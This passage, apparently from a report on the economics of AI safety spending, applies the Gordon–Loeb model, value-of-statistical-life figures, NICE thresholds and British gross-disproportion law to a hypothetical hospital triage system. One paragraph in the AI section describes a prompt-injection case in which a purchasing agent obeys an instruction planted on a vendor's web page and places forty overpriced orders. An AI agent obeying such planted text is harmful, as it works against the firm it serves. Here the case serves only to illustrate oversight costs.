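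Gordon and Loeb hold the threat constant, but attackers can react. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models an attacker who also weighs costs and gains. In that model, a defender may do best to spend as much as the entire potential loss. This matters for AI systems that people try to misuse, but much less for a triage system whose main danger is accidental error.

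The 37% ceiling applies to spending in a single period. Krutilla and colleagues extend the model to software, equipment and trained staff that last for years. The value of these assets can reach 0.37/(r + δ) times the yearly expected loss, where r is the discount rate and δ is the rate at which the assets wear out. With r at 10% and δ at 20%, that is 1.23 times the yearly loss, but the yearly cost of holding the assets stays below 37% of that loss. A developer that builds a reusable set of tests should therefore compare the tests' yearly cost, rather than their upfront cost, with a year's expected loss.

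### The ceiling in the triage case

If the hospital values each life at $10 million, the 20 deaths from a flawed triage system are a loss of $200 million. With a 10% chance of a flaw, the expected loss is $20 million and the spending ceiling is $20 million/e, or about $7.4 million. The ceiling should be calculated from the expected loss, but the 2019 survey at one point gives the bound as 37% of "potential losses", which would put the hospital's ceiling at $74 million.

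The right budget may be lower than the ceiling. If protection followed the curve in the table, the hospital should spend about $3.5 million, or 7% of the $50 million development cost. The rival supplier that adapted an existing model for $5 million would face the same expected loss, so it should also spend about $3.5 million, or 69% of its development cost.

*Investing in Cybersecurity* (Gordon, Loeb and Zhou, 2016) suggests a way to reach such a figure without calculus. The firm keeps spending until the next $1 million would save less than $1 million. One of the paper's examples has the same $20 million expected loss and the same curve. The first million saves $10 million, the second $3.3 million, the third $1.7 million and the fourth exactly $1 million, so the firm spends $4 million. This differs slightly from $3.5 million because the firm spends in whole millions.

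A decisive test could be worth more than the $7.4 million. Suppose the hospital would deploy the system without a test, and a perfect test would show whether the system is flawed. The hospital would then never deploy a flawed system, so the test would prevent the entire expected loss and be worth up to $20 million.

This doesn't contradict Lelarge's proof. The Gordon–Loeb model covers gradual protection with diminishing returns, for a firm that will keep the asset regardless. The hospital may learn nothing from half a test. In that case the expected loss stays at $20 million until the test is complete, then drops straight to zero, so the curve is not log-convex. The test also differs from a safeguard in that it stops the deployment and leaves the flaw in place.

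The ceiling suits continuous monitoring better. A hospital that has clinicians recheck a sample of the system's decisions can start with the riskiest cases and then widen the sample, so each extra reviewer will probably prevent less harm than the one before.

### Uses in AI

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) extends the model's ceiling to the cost of overseeing AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as placing orders or sending messages. This cost includes human reviewers, automatic cut-offs and records of what the agents did. Darapaneni and colleagues think the oversight budget should not exceed a third of the expected harm from the agents' actions, and they describe an organisation that spends more as "over-insuring".

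In one example, a purchasing agent reads a vendor's web page containing a planted instruction to ignore a rival's prices, then places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. If each order should have cost $10,000, the firm loses $80,000. If the chance of such an incident is 10% a year, the expected annual loss is $8,000, and the ceiling on spending to prevent it is less than $3,000 a year.

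That limit is too strict for some of the controls on their list. An automatic cut-off that stops the agent after three unusual orders is a single purchase that removes most of the loss. If it cost $4,000 a year and prevented nearly all of the $8,000 expected loss, the firm should buy it, even though it would cost half that amount. The authors also explain that an organisation needs records of its agents' actions before it can estimate the expected harm, so it has to spend some of the oversight budget before it can calculate the limit.

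Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, arrives at the same mathematics from machine learning, as part of a model of competing firms. A firm's cost per unit of output is

a + b/n^β,

where n is the effective amount of data used for safety training, b/n^β is the cost of accidents that more training could prevent, and a is everything else. Tsoy notes that this is mathematically identical to one of Gordon and Loeb's forms. The reason for choosing it is different, though. It comes from neural scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors fall as its training data grows.

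This partly answers Willemson's complaint, since researchers can measure how quickly errors fall. It also suggests a lower ceiling on spending. Gordon and Loeb assumed that β was at least 1, while Tsoy allows any positive value. If β were 0.5, a developer would need four times as much data to halve the preventable accidents, and Gordon and Loeb's formula for the largest share of the expected loss worth spending would give 19% instead of 37%. The slower the errors fall, the less it pays to spend against a given expected loss. But Tsoy's curve describes safety training, which is mitigation, and it may not fit audits or tests. Tsoy's analysis also covers only smaller errors, not catastrophic risks.

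### Losses that others bear or nobody can estimate

Gordon and Loeb's original model counts only the firm's own losses. Suppose the hospital expects to pay $4 million of the $20 million expected loss through legal claims, and patients bear the other $16 million. The ceiling on the hospital's spending would be 37% of $4 million, or about $1.5 million. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou describe a later version of the model that applies the 37% to private and external losses together, so the ceiling for society would be $7.4 million.

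The 37% ceiling thus still holds when others bear losses, provided the analyst counts those losses too. As a share of the firm's own expected loss, however, the ceiling can be much higher, and it passes 100% once the expected harm to others is more than about 1.72 times the firm's own expected loss. In the hospital's case, the harm to others is four times its own loss, so the ceiling is 184% of its own loss. A developer that spends no more than 37% of its own expected loss may therefore be spending far too little.

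Gordon and Loeb say their model is not meant for cases "where a loss could be catastrophic". It assumes that a firm cares only about the average outcome, so a 1% chance of losing $1 billion is no worse than a certain loss of $10 million. A firm that would pay extra to avoid the gamble should spend more than the model suggests.

The model also requires a probability, and Gordon and Loeb admit that there is no simple way to find one. The ceiling is proportional to that probability, so if the chance of a flaw in the triage system could be anything from 0.1% to 10%, the ceiling could be anything from $74,000 to $7.4 million.

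Even so, the hospital can work backwards from the $2.5 million budget that the 5% rule gave it. For gradual protection on a log-convex curve, that budget is certainly too high if the expected loss is below $6.8 million, which corresponds to a 3.4% chance of a flaw. The hospital then only has to judge whether the chance is above or below 3.4%, which may be easier than settling on a single figure.

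## Putting a money value on lives at risk

The $20 million expected loss in the triage case depends on pricing each death at $10 million. Governments use a price like this, called the value of a statistical life (VSL), to decide how much to spend on safer roads, cleaner air and safer workplaces.

### What the figure measures

Suppose people would pay w dollars each, on average, to lower their risk of dying in the next year by Δp. Then

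VSL = w / Δp.

The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives the standard example, in which 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to reduce their risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Dividing $100 by 1/100,000 gives a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million. This equals the total the group would pay, for which it could expect one fewer death. The life saved is "statistical" because nobody knows in advance whose it will be.

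EPA has also proposed stating the value per "micro-risk", a one-in-a-million chance of death, because people often mistake the VSL for a price on individual lives. A VSL of $10 million equals $10 per micro-risk. Suppose the hospital would use its triage system on 100,000 patients before withdrawing it. Two expected deaths would then mean a risk of 20 in a million for each patient. Removing that risk is worth $200 per patient, or $20 million in total.

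The VSL is not what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising public spending, calls its equivalent the value of a prevented fatality and warns that it is "not the value of a life". The Treasury does not intend it for emergencies or rescues. A hospital can use the figure to decide whether to test a triage system, but not to decide how much effort to put into saving a patient dying in the waiting room.

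The calculation works only for small risks. Someone who would pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death would, at the same rate, have to pay $5 million to remove a 1 in 2 risk, and few people have that much. EPA's rules typically cut a person's yearly risk by no more than 1 in 1,000. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the same rate to a 1% risk of death from AI, which gives $100,000 per person.

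### How economists estimate it

Most of the evidence comes from wages. If two jobs are alike except that one carries an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year and pays $1,000 more a year, workers who take the riskier job accept $1,000 for the risk, which implies a VSL of $10 million. Real jobs also differ in skill, comfort and security, so economists have to separate the extra pay for danger from pay differences due to these other factors.

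Estimating the value of a life from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs is difficult when the risk data are crude. If a dataset gives roofers and office clerks in the same industry the same average risk, estimates of either group's extra pay for danger will be wrong. Workers may also misjudge the risks they face. And people who choose dangerous work may mind danger less than hospital patients do, which would make the estimated value too low for patients.

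Surveys avoid some of these problems by describing a risk and asking people what they would pay to reduce it. But respondents don't have to hand over any money, and HM Treasury warns that their answers are often biased or inconsistent. It wants analysts to use surveys only where they lack robust evidence from behaviour.

A well-known difficulty is that people may say they would pay much the same amount whatever the size of the risk. If they would pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, and also $100 to remove a 2 in 100,000 risk, the first answer implies a VSL of $10 million and the second implies $5 million. *A scoping study on the valuation of risks to life and health* (Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports that giving respondents better information reduces this problem but has not produced agreement. Estimates of the value of one extra year of life in the studies it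 reviewed range from £216 to £230,113.

EPA's official figure combines 26 estimates, 21 from wages and five from surveys, ranging from $1.34 million to $30.23 million. The survey estimates average about $6.2 million and the wage estimates about $11.7 million, so the result depends partly on how many of each the agency included. Estimates by the same researchers can also differ widely between countries. Kniesner and Leeth found $1.34 million in the United States, $7.39 million in Australia and $17.02 million in Japan.

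### Official figures

The US Department of Transportation currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million in 2025 dollars (*Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis*, 2021, last updated March 2026). EPA (2024) recommends $10.7 million in 2022 dollars. Inflation explains part of the gap, but the Department of Transportation's figure for 2022 was $12.5 million, so the agencies also disagree about the value itself.

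The Department of Transportation and EPA base their values on different evidence and update them differently. The Department of Transportation set its starting value of $9.1 million in *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013), and raises it each year with both prices and real incomes. EPA still relies on studies published between 1974 and 1991, and adjusts their results only for prices. It concedes that these studies may reflect outdated incomes and attitudes to risk, and is considering newer ones.

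Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), puts the cost of a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices in its *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*. Of that, £1,694,000 is the human cost and £570,000 is financial costs. At $1.30 to the pound, the total is about $2.9 million, roughly a fifth of the Department of Transportation's figure.

Lower British incomes explain some of this difference, but probably not most of it. Chilton and colleagues trace the British government's value of a prevented fatality to a very small survey from the 1990s. The value was £1 million in 1997 prices, and officials have since updated it without asking the public again. Some critics would replace it with the J-value, a measure of safety spending based on its effect on life expectancy and income.

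### The value of the triage test

The test catches 80% of flaws, so it can prevent most of the two expected deaths. If the hospital would otherwise deploy the system, and cancels deployment when the test reports a flaw, the number of expected deaths the test averts is

0.10 × 0.80 × 20 = 1.6.

Preventing 1.6 expected deaths, valued at $10 million each, is worth $16 million before subtracting the cost of the test and the benefit lost when a false alarm keeps a safe system out of use. The other 0.4 expected deaths come from flaws that the test misses.

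The official figures change the result substantially. The last column of the table applies the Gordon–Loeb ceiling on gradual protection, which is 37% of the expected loss.

| Value used | Per death | Two expected deaths | 1.6 deaths averted | 37% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round figure | $10.0 million | $20.0 million | $16.0 million | $7.4 million |
| US Department of Transportation | $14.2 million | $28.4 million | $22.7 million | $10.4 million |
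| EPA, 2022 dollars | $10.7 million | $21.4 million | $17.1 million | $7.9 million |
| HSE, at $1.30 to the pound | $2.9 million | $5.9 million | $4.7 million | $2.2 million |

The ceiling is lower than the $2.5 million calculated for the hospital under the 5% rule if we use the British figure, but at least three times that amount if we use either American figure.

The choice of figure has less effect on whether to deploy the system untested. Doing so offers a 90% chance of $40 million in benefit, or $36 million on average, but leads to two expected deaths. It therefore looks worthwhile if the value per death is below $18 million. HM Treasury calls this kind of break-even point a switching value, and recommends calculating one whenever an important assumption is uncertain.

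All the official figures are below $18 million, as are 22 of the 26 estimates behind EPA's. But in 2013 the Department of Transportation told analysts to repeat their calculations with a high value of $12.9 million, 42% above its main one, and the same increase today would give about $20 million. At that value the hospital should not deploy the system untested, and a test would be useful mainly because it could clear a sound system for use.

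### Income and age

People with more money can pay more for safety. If analysts used each group's willingness to pay, a hospital in a rich district would have reason to test its triage system more thoroughly than one in a poor district, even with the same number of lives at risk. The EPA avoids this by using the same value for everyone, regardless of income.

HM Treasury offers another correction, which gives more weight to benefits that go to poorer groups. The weight is

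(national median income / group's median income)^1.3.

A group with half the national median income gets a weight of about 2.5. If its members would pay only $40 for a cut in risk that people on the median income value at $100, weighting raises the $40 to about $98, which almost eliminates the difference.

Using a single value may force poorer people to buy more safety than they want when they pay for the safety measure themselves, for instance through higher prices. This is less of a concern for patients who don't pay for the triage test, but it arises again when a developer sells one system around the world. OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* provides separate estimates for high-income countries and for low- and middle-income ones, but a developer that used them would count the same fatal error as a smaller loss in a poorer country.

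Age raises a similar question, since preventing a death gives a child many more years than it gives a 90-year-old. Analysts can value years of life instead, but this can greatly change the answer. The British guidance that Chilton and colleagues reviewed valued a prevented fatality at £1.6 million and a year of life at £60,000. For a patient with five years left to live, counting years gives £300,000, less than a fifth of the value of a prevented fatality. If many of the triage system's victims would be old and frail, the choice of method could matter more than the accuracy of either figure.

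EPA recommends against the life-year method because it assumes that every year of life is worth the same, which the evidence does not clearly support. Some studies find that willingness to pay peaks in middle age, others that it keeps rising with age, and others no clear pattern. Governments have also struggled with setting a higher value for the young. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance that valued children's lives at twice the adult rate. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026 over legal and fairness problems and went back to one value for all ages, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*.

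### Risks that people did not choose

A roofer is paid for danger and can look for another job, but a patient who arrives by ambulance has not agreed to let an AI system decide how long to wait, and may not know the system exists. EPA reports that whether people choose and control a risk seems to affect how they value it, but researchers disagree about the direction and size of the effect. The agency therefore does not adjust its main estimates for choice and control, and leaves that adjustment to sensitivity tests.

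Such a test could change the decision in the triage case. If the hospital doubled the value to $20 million because patients had not consented to the risk, the value would exceed the $18 million switching point, and the hospital should not deploy the system untested.

A higher price may still not answer the objection. EPA explains that a policy passes a benefit-cost test if the people who gain could, in principle, compensate those who lose. They don't have to, and no one can compensate a patient whom the system kills. A hospital can accept this and treat consent and fairness as separate limits on what it may do. The VSL can then help it decide how much to spend on safety within those limits, but not whether it may impose the risk.

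HM Treasury's answer to people who would rather not price lives is that leaving the risk out of an appraisal would in effect value safety at zero. A recent American case supports this. In January 2026, the EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine-particle and ozone pollution, while still counting industry's costs in dollars. It argued that its earlier estimates had made those benefits look better understood than they were.

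Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, reply that the agency had published ranges and sensitivity tests for decades. They add that costs are uncertain too, though they found only six lines about this in the new analysis. Hubbell led the EPA team that developed its software for estimating such benefits, so he has a stake in the method, but they are right about the imbalance. A rule with costs in dollars and benefits in tonnes of pollution will tend to look like poor value, however many deaths it prevents. An AI developer that recorded the price of each test but put no value on the harm the tests prevented would have the same problem.

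### Harms other than death

A flawed triage system would probably injure more people than it killed. The VSL doesn't cover injuries, so analysts need separate values for them. The US Department of Transportation sets some in *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016), and HSE values an injury that keeps someone off work for a week or more at £45,600. At that price, 1,000 such injuries cost about as much as 20 deaths. HSE derived its figures for injuries at work, so a hospital would have to check whether they suit its patients. For lasting harm, health economists often use the quality-adjusted life year, which combines length of life and health in one measure.

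The harm from fraud is easier to value, because victims lose money, but the sums lost don't include distress or the time spent putting things right. The British Home Office's published estimates of what different crimes cost society can fill part of the gap.

Loss of privacy is harder to price, but a switching value can help. Suppose an audit of how the triage system handles patient records costs $1 million and is expected to save $600,000 in legal and repair costs. The audit is worth buying if the added privacy is worth at least $400,000, which is the switching value. That is $2 for each of the 200,000 patients on file. The hospital can judge whether its patients would pay that much without estimating exactly what their privacy is worth.

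### Why $10 million and $5,000 do not conflict

The charity evaluator GiveWell recommends programmes in poor countries that save a life for about $5,000. That figure is the cost of saving a life in one particular way, whereas a VSL of $10 million reflects willingness to pay, the most that people would give up for a reduction in risk. People may be willing to pay far more for something than it costs, so the gap between the two figures does not mean that rich countries pay 2,000 times too much for safety.

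If the triage test costs $2 million and averts 1.6 expected deaths, its price of supply is $1.25 million per life saved. That is less than the $10 million per life that its patients' safety is worth, so the hospital should buy the test. If it valued a life at $5,000 instead, it would refuse to pay more than $8,000 for the test. Cheaper ways to save lives abroad do not make its own patients' safety less valuable, and the hospital is responsible for the risk it creates.

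A donor who wants to save as many lives as possible, and is free to give to anyone, should compare what it costs to save a life each way. The charities would save about 400 lives with the same $2 million. This comparison matters for AI assurance because philanthropists fund much of the non-profit testing of advanced models, and many of these donors could give to global health instead.

A test can save lives for less money than the charities when many users share it. Suppose the donor's $2 million pays for a test that 1,000 hospitals can apply to the same triage system at no extra cost. If each hospital faces the risk in the example, the test averts 1,600 expected deaths at $1,250 each. It would cost less per life than the charities as long as the chance of a flaw was above 2.5%.

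## Price limits and the test of gross disproportion

The value of a statistical life puts a price on safety, but a health service with a fixed budget may have to stop spending well below that price, and British safety law can require a firm to spend well above it.

A health service uses a cost-effectiveness threshold, the highest price per unit of health or safety that a decision-maker will pay. When the budget is fixed, the threshold should reflect what the same money would achieve elsewhere, whereas the value of a statistical life reflects willingness to pay. Suppose the least productive £1 million in a health service buys 40 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), at £25,000 each. If managers move that million to a new drug costing £50,000 per QALY, the patients who take the drug gain 20 QALYs and other patients lose 40. Patients as a whole lose 20 QALYs, even though the drug may well be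 worth £50,000 per QALY to the people who need it.

### The English health service's limit

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) judges which medicines the English health service should buy. Its standard limit is now £25,000 to £35,000 per quality-adjusted life year. Until April 2026 the limit was £20,000 to £30,000, and it had not been formally raised since NICE was created in 1999, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States*. NICE already recommends about 70 treatments a year, 91% of those it evaluates, and expects the higher limit to add three to five.

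Ministers set the new limit as part of a trade deal. The blogger occamresearch complains in *The £25,000 to £35,000 Answer* that no review of what the money would achieve elsewhere prompted the change. That is a fair objection if the limit is meant to reflect such a review. If the health service can still buy a QALY for £25,000 elsewhere, other patients lose 1.4 QALYs for each one it buys at £35,000. In November 2026 the drug makers' trade body estimated that 15,000 patients a year could benefit (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). Judging the net effect would also require counting the patients who lose the care that the same money would have bought.

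The limit also varies. For ultra-rare diseases NICE uses £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY, because companies find it hard to develop medicines and gather evidence for so few patients. The new standard range applies only to products that go through technology appraisal, and NICE is waiting for the government to say whether the range will extend to its other work, including digital products.

The triage hospital's budget would be much smaller under a limit of this kind than under the value of a statistical life. If each victim of a flawed system would lose 10 QALYs, the 1.6 expected deaths that the test averts amount to 16 QALYs, worth £560,000 at the top of NICE's range, or about $730,000. The same deaths were worth $16 million at $10 million each.

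Spackman (2009) explains in *Review of the J-value literature* that part of the gap comes from what each figure measures. The value of a statistical life is an amount of private consumption people would forgo. NICE's limit is an amount of public spending, and a pound of public spending costs society more than a pound of consumption because taxes distort the economy. The right figure for the hospital therefore depends on who pays. If the money would otherwise treat patients, the hospital should consider how much health it would give up. If the developer pays for the test out of its profits, no patient loses treatment, so the value of a statistical life is the better guide.

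### Reasonable practicability

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires British employers to protect their workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Many engineers and regulators describe the same duty as reducing risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In the leading case, Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), the Court of Appeal considered whether a mine owner could reasonably have secured the roof and sides of an underground road.

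Lord Justice Asquith described a pair of scales, with the risk on one side and the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", on the other. The owner may leave out a safety measure only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. HSE reads this as a deliberate bias towards safety.

Asquith's wording puts the burden of proof on the firm. If a miner is injured, the owner has to prove that better roof supports were clearly not worth the money. This seems sensible, because the owner chose to run the mine, knows its hazards and can find out what supports cost, while the miner can do little of this. A patient is in a similar position with respect to the supplier of a triage system.

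HSE's guidance also limits the costs a firm may count against a safety measure. The firm may count only spending that the measure requires, and it must subtract any savings the measure brings. Whether the firm can afford the measure is irrelevant. Under HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, a firm whose shutdown only postpones production may count interest on the postponed income and some extra running costs, but not the income itself. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that released a model two months late could not count two months' revenue if it would earn that revenue later.

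### How much disproportion is gross

Under the checklist, the analyst applies the legal test by dividing the cost of a measure by its benefit and comparing the result with a disproportion factor, which is how many times the benefit the cost may be before the firm can refuse the measure. HSE's nuclear inspectors start from the factors that the regulator gave to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, which HSE lists as 2 for low risks to the public, up to 3 for risks to workers, and 10 for high risks to the public.

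These are rules of thumb. HSE has no formula for deciding when disproportion becomes gross, and the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what to take into account. Inspectors judge case by case. A firm cannot rely on a cost-benefit analysis alone, or use one to justify an intolerable risk or plainly poor engineering.

HSE's worked example is a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40 and hurt 300 others. Engineers put the chance of an explosion at 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. At the 2003 prices HSE used, eliminating the risk is worth £9,283. Because the consequences would be so severe, HSE applies a factor of 10, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000.

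The triage system could also kill 20 people, but its 10% chance of a flaw is 400 times the plant's lifetime chance of exploding. At the same £1,336,800 per death, removing the risk would be worth about £2.7 million before applying any disproportion factor. How much a firm must spend therefore depends on the likelihood of an accident as well as its size.

HSE gives two reasons for raising the factor as the risk rises. The first is that estimates of cost and benefit are imprecise, and an error in them kills more people when the risk is high. The second is that society objects more to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each. The second reason applies less clearly to the triage system, because its victims would die one by one over months, though all from the same flaw.

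A disproportion factor of 2 changes the marginal rule so that the firm keeps spending until its last dollar buys only 50 cents of benefit. With a factor of 10, it keeps spending until the last dollar buys only 10 cents. On the Gordon–Loeb curve used earlier, the hospital's best spending on gradual protection rises from $3.5 million to $5.3 million with a factor of 2 and to $13.1 million with a factor of 10. The last figure exceeds the 37% ceiling of $7.4 million because that ceiling counts each dollar of loss only once.

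### A $25 million test

Suppose the triage test costs $25 million. The hospital also has to allow for false alarms. The chance that the system is sound and the test wrongly condemns it is 0.90 × 0.05, or 4.5%, and the loss would be $40 million, so false alarms cost $1.8 million on average. The price per expected death averted is

($25 million + $1.8 million) / 1.6 = $16.75 million.

If preventing a death is valued at $10 million, the test costs 1.675 times its benefit, so it fails a simple cost-benefit comparison. With a disproportion factor of 2, however, the hospital has to buy it, because the cost is less than twice the benefit.

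The $1.8 million might not all count in a British case, because the checklist excludes costs that fall on anyone but the firm. If patients would bear the whole loss from a wrongly rejected system, the price drops to $15.6 million per death, and neither verdict changes. The value placed on preventing a death matters more. HSE's own figure is about $2.9 million, which makes the cost 5.7 times the benefit. The hospital could then refuse the test under a factor of 2 or 3 but not under a factor of 10. An analyst who combines British factors with an American value of life gets a stricter rule than either country applies.

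A further difficulty is that the hospital could also avoid the risk by not deploying the system. This would avert both expected deaths but give up $36 million of expected benefit.

| Comparison | Extra cost | Expected deaths averted | Cost per death averted | Cost divided by benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test first, instead of deploying untested | $26.8 million | 1.6 | $16.75 million | 1.68 |
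| Do not deploy, instead of deploying untested | $36.0 million | 2.0 | $18.0 million | 1.80 |
| Do not deploy, instead of testing first | $9.2 million | 0.4 | $23.0 million | 2.30 |

Compared with deploying the system untested, testing it and abandoning it each cost less than twice what they gain. Under HSE's guidance, firms should choose the option with the lowest remaining risk among those whose cost is not grossly disproportionate, which here means abandoning the system. But if the hospital takes testing as its starting point, abandoning the system costs 2.3 times what it gains, and the hospital may go ahead with the test.

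HSE normally measures each option against the present situation. For a new installation, it starts instead from an option already known to be reasonably practicable, such as existing good practice. So if hospitals generally agreed that such systems need a test like this one, the hospital would start from the test and could deploy a system that passed. Without that agreement, it might conclude from the same numbers that it should give up the system.

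### Attacks on the test

Several critics want to abolish the requirement that disproportion be gross. Spackman reports that outside experts consider it outdated now that governments value safety by what people would pay for it, and that a House of Lords committee condemned it in 2006. Presumably they worry that spending up to the value per death already buys as much safety as people want, so a multiplier buys more than that. The law firm Burges Salmon recounts that a judge in Baker v Quantum, a 2011 Supreme Court case, called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute.

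The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) asked ministers, rather than individual regulators, to define how much risk is tolerable, and proposed replacing gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate to the risk. In March 2026 the UK Government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation by the end of the year. It complained that regulators aim to hold the public's radiation dose from nuclear sites to 0.02 millisieverts, when the average person in Britain receives 2.6 a year from all sources. It said this leads to expensive upgrades with no health benefit.

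By late September the government's clarification of risk definitions was more than 90 days late (Wangmo, 2026, *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission is moving in the same direction. In July it proposed dropping its 50-year-old principle of minimising radiation exposure (ABC News, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*).

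Switching to plain proportionality could reverse the decision on the $25 million test, which costs 1.675 times its benefit. Whether that would be an improvement depends on the accuracy of the value per death. If that value is too low, the disproportion factor corrects some of the error, and removing the factor would leave people with less protection than they would pay for.

### The J-value

The University of Bristol's *Research review shows that safety is valued too low* describes why Philip Thomas, a professor of risk management there, thinks the British value is much too low. The official figure was £1.83 million in 2016, and the survey behind it covered only 167 people. The survey team had set aside the results of an earlier survey, but Thomas and his colleague Ian Waddington consider those answers entirely rational and calculate that they imply £16 million to £22 million per life. At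 that value, roughly $21 million to $29 million, the hospital should buy the $25 million test even without a disproportion factor.

Thomas would rather not rely on surveys at all. His J-value (J for judgement) starts from a life-quality index, which Canadian researchers developed in the 1990s:

Q = G^q × X.

G is average yearly income, X is average remaining life expectancy, and q measures how much income counts relative to length of life. A safety measure lengthens life but costs money, so it raises X and lowers the income people have left. For small changes, the index stays the same or rises as long as

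ΔG ≤ G × ΔX / (q × X),

where ΔG is the yearly cost per person and ΔX is the gain in life expectancy. Multiplying the largest acceptable ΔG by the number of people gives the most it is reasonable to spend. The J-value is the actual cost divided by that maximum. If J is above 1, the measure takes more from people's quality of life through its cost than it adds through longer life, and Thomas and Waddington (2019), in *Fallacies in criticisms of the J-value*, advise against spending the money that way.

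The value of q comes from working hours. People who work an eighth of their time, averaged over their whole lives, work one hour for every seven they don't. If they have chosen that balance to make their lives as good as possible, q is 1/7. Suppose average income is £30,000 and a measure lengthens life expectancy by 0.01%, or about a day and a half for someone with 40 years left. People should be willing to give up seven times that percentage of their income, 0.07%, which is £21 a year. For 100,000 people the maximum is £2.1 million a year. A measure that costs £4.2 million a year has a J-value of 2, and one that costs £1.05 million a year has a J-value of 0.5.

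In practice the method values a life at about four times the official British figure. It also gives more weight to victims with longer to live. If each victim of the triage system lost five years of life rather than 40, the J-value of the same test would be eight times as high.

HSE commissioned the consultancy NERA to review the method, and Spackman wrote the report. He praised Thomas's team for publicising how widely safety spending varies. For example, one British nuclear company built plants to remove a radioactive pollutant at very poor value for money, while the health service turned down a drug that would have saved far more years of life. But he thought comparing the cost per death prevented would show this more simply, and he found the index too crude to replace existing methods. It infers what people would pay for safety from how long they work, though few employees can choose their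 hours freely. It also leaves out injuries and illness, and it combines the value of life, the number of people and the size of the risk into one number, which makes each of them hard for an official to check.

Thomas and Jones (2011), in *Response to "Review of the J-value literature"*, replied that Spackman had left out all eight of their papers on radiation, although HSE wanted the review for nuclear safety. Radiation often kills decades after exposure. Using a single value per death gives the same weight to someone who dies at 70 from an accident 30 years earlier as to someone killed at 40, whereas valuing lost life expectancy distinguishes between them. They also pointed out that Spackman had recently helped to recommend to HSE a model that valued remaining life expectancy, the principle he now called questionable.

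Thomas and Jones win the argument on delayed deaths and on Spackman's inconsistency, but their answer on transparency is weaker. They say that about 160 pages of published papers set out all their assumptions, but that does not help an official who sees only a J of 1.4. Publishing the assumptions also does not show that working hours reveal what people would pay for safety. Thomas and Waddington call the method "fully objective" because its inputs are economic and actuarial statistics. But the decision to combine them in this formula is a judgment about what people want, even if the statistics themselves are objective.

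Jones-Lee and Chilton, who helped design the official survey, raised another objection in 2017. Halving a person's risk of death at 80 adds about six times as much life expectancy as halving it at 40, so they doubted that a gain in life expectancy measures what people care about. Thomas and Waddington answer that the reduction in risk at 80 is about 40 times as large and would cost much more. Their answer addresses the J-value results for the two options, but not whether a 40-year-old would value them in proportion to the years gained.

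### What the tests need from AI

All these methods need an estimate of how much risk a measure averts. HSE's chemical engineers could start from an explosion rate of 1 in 100,000 a year. An AI developer may not know how likely a serious flaw is or how often its test would catch one.

Suppose the triage test costs only $1 million. If the chance of a flaw is 10%, the test's cost, including false alarms, is about a fifth of its benefit, and the hospital must buy it. If the chance is 0.1%, the test averts only 0.016 expected deaths, and false alarms raise its cost to about $3 million. That is 19 times the benefit, so the hospital could refuse to buy the test even with a disproportion factor of 10.

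British practice partly resolves such doubts by counting them against the firm. HSE expects cautious inputs and says some of them may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. If a firm has not used the most cautious values, and the ratio of cost to benefit exceeds the disproportion factor by less than that range, its case for refusing a measure is not compelling. A developer that wants to refuse an expensive test therefore has a reason to gather evidence that the risk is low. But where the uncertainty is a hundredfold, as in the triage example, a firm may be unable to justify refusing any measure, and the rule would then no longer limit its spending.

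ORR's *Assessing whether risks on Britain’s railways have been reduced SFAIRP* (2025), guidance from the rail regulator, allows structured workshops and expert judgment in place of a calculation when a risk is hard to quantify. AI developers could use the same methods, though their experts would have far fewer past accidents to draw on than railway engineers have.

Most British safety decisions never reach this point. HSE says it probably makes most of its judgments by comparing what a firm does with relevant good practice, meaning the precautions it already accepts as sufficient for a hazard. A firm that follows good practice rarely has to calculate risks and costs itself, because whoever established the practice has already considered them. A firm cannot use a cost-benefit analysis to justify departing from good practice unless it shows that its alternative is at least as effective.

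AI often has no such body of practice, especially for the most advanced models, whose capabilities can change faster than regulators can agree on a standard. Copying competitors would not solve this, since HSE warns that even a universal practice in an industry may not be good practice. Developers could borrow practices from other dangerous industries, as the government now wants nuclear firms to do, but they could also copy those industries' faults. The government also complains that nuclear safety cases have become excessively detailed documents, which consultants write to satisfy regulators. An AI developer could spend heavily on such paperwork and learn little about whether its system is safe.

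## What a test is worth before a decision

Cost-benefit and disproportion tests both need an estimate of a safety measure's benefit. For a piece of evidence, value-of-information analysis estimates this by comparing how well a decision-maker can expect to do with and without it. The difference is the most the evidence is worth.

### Choosing an experiment before seeing its result

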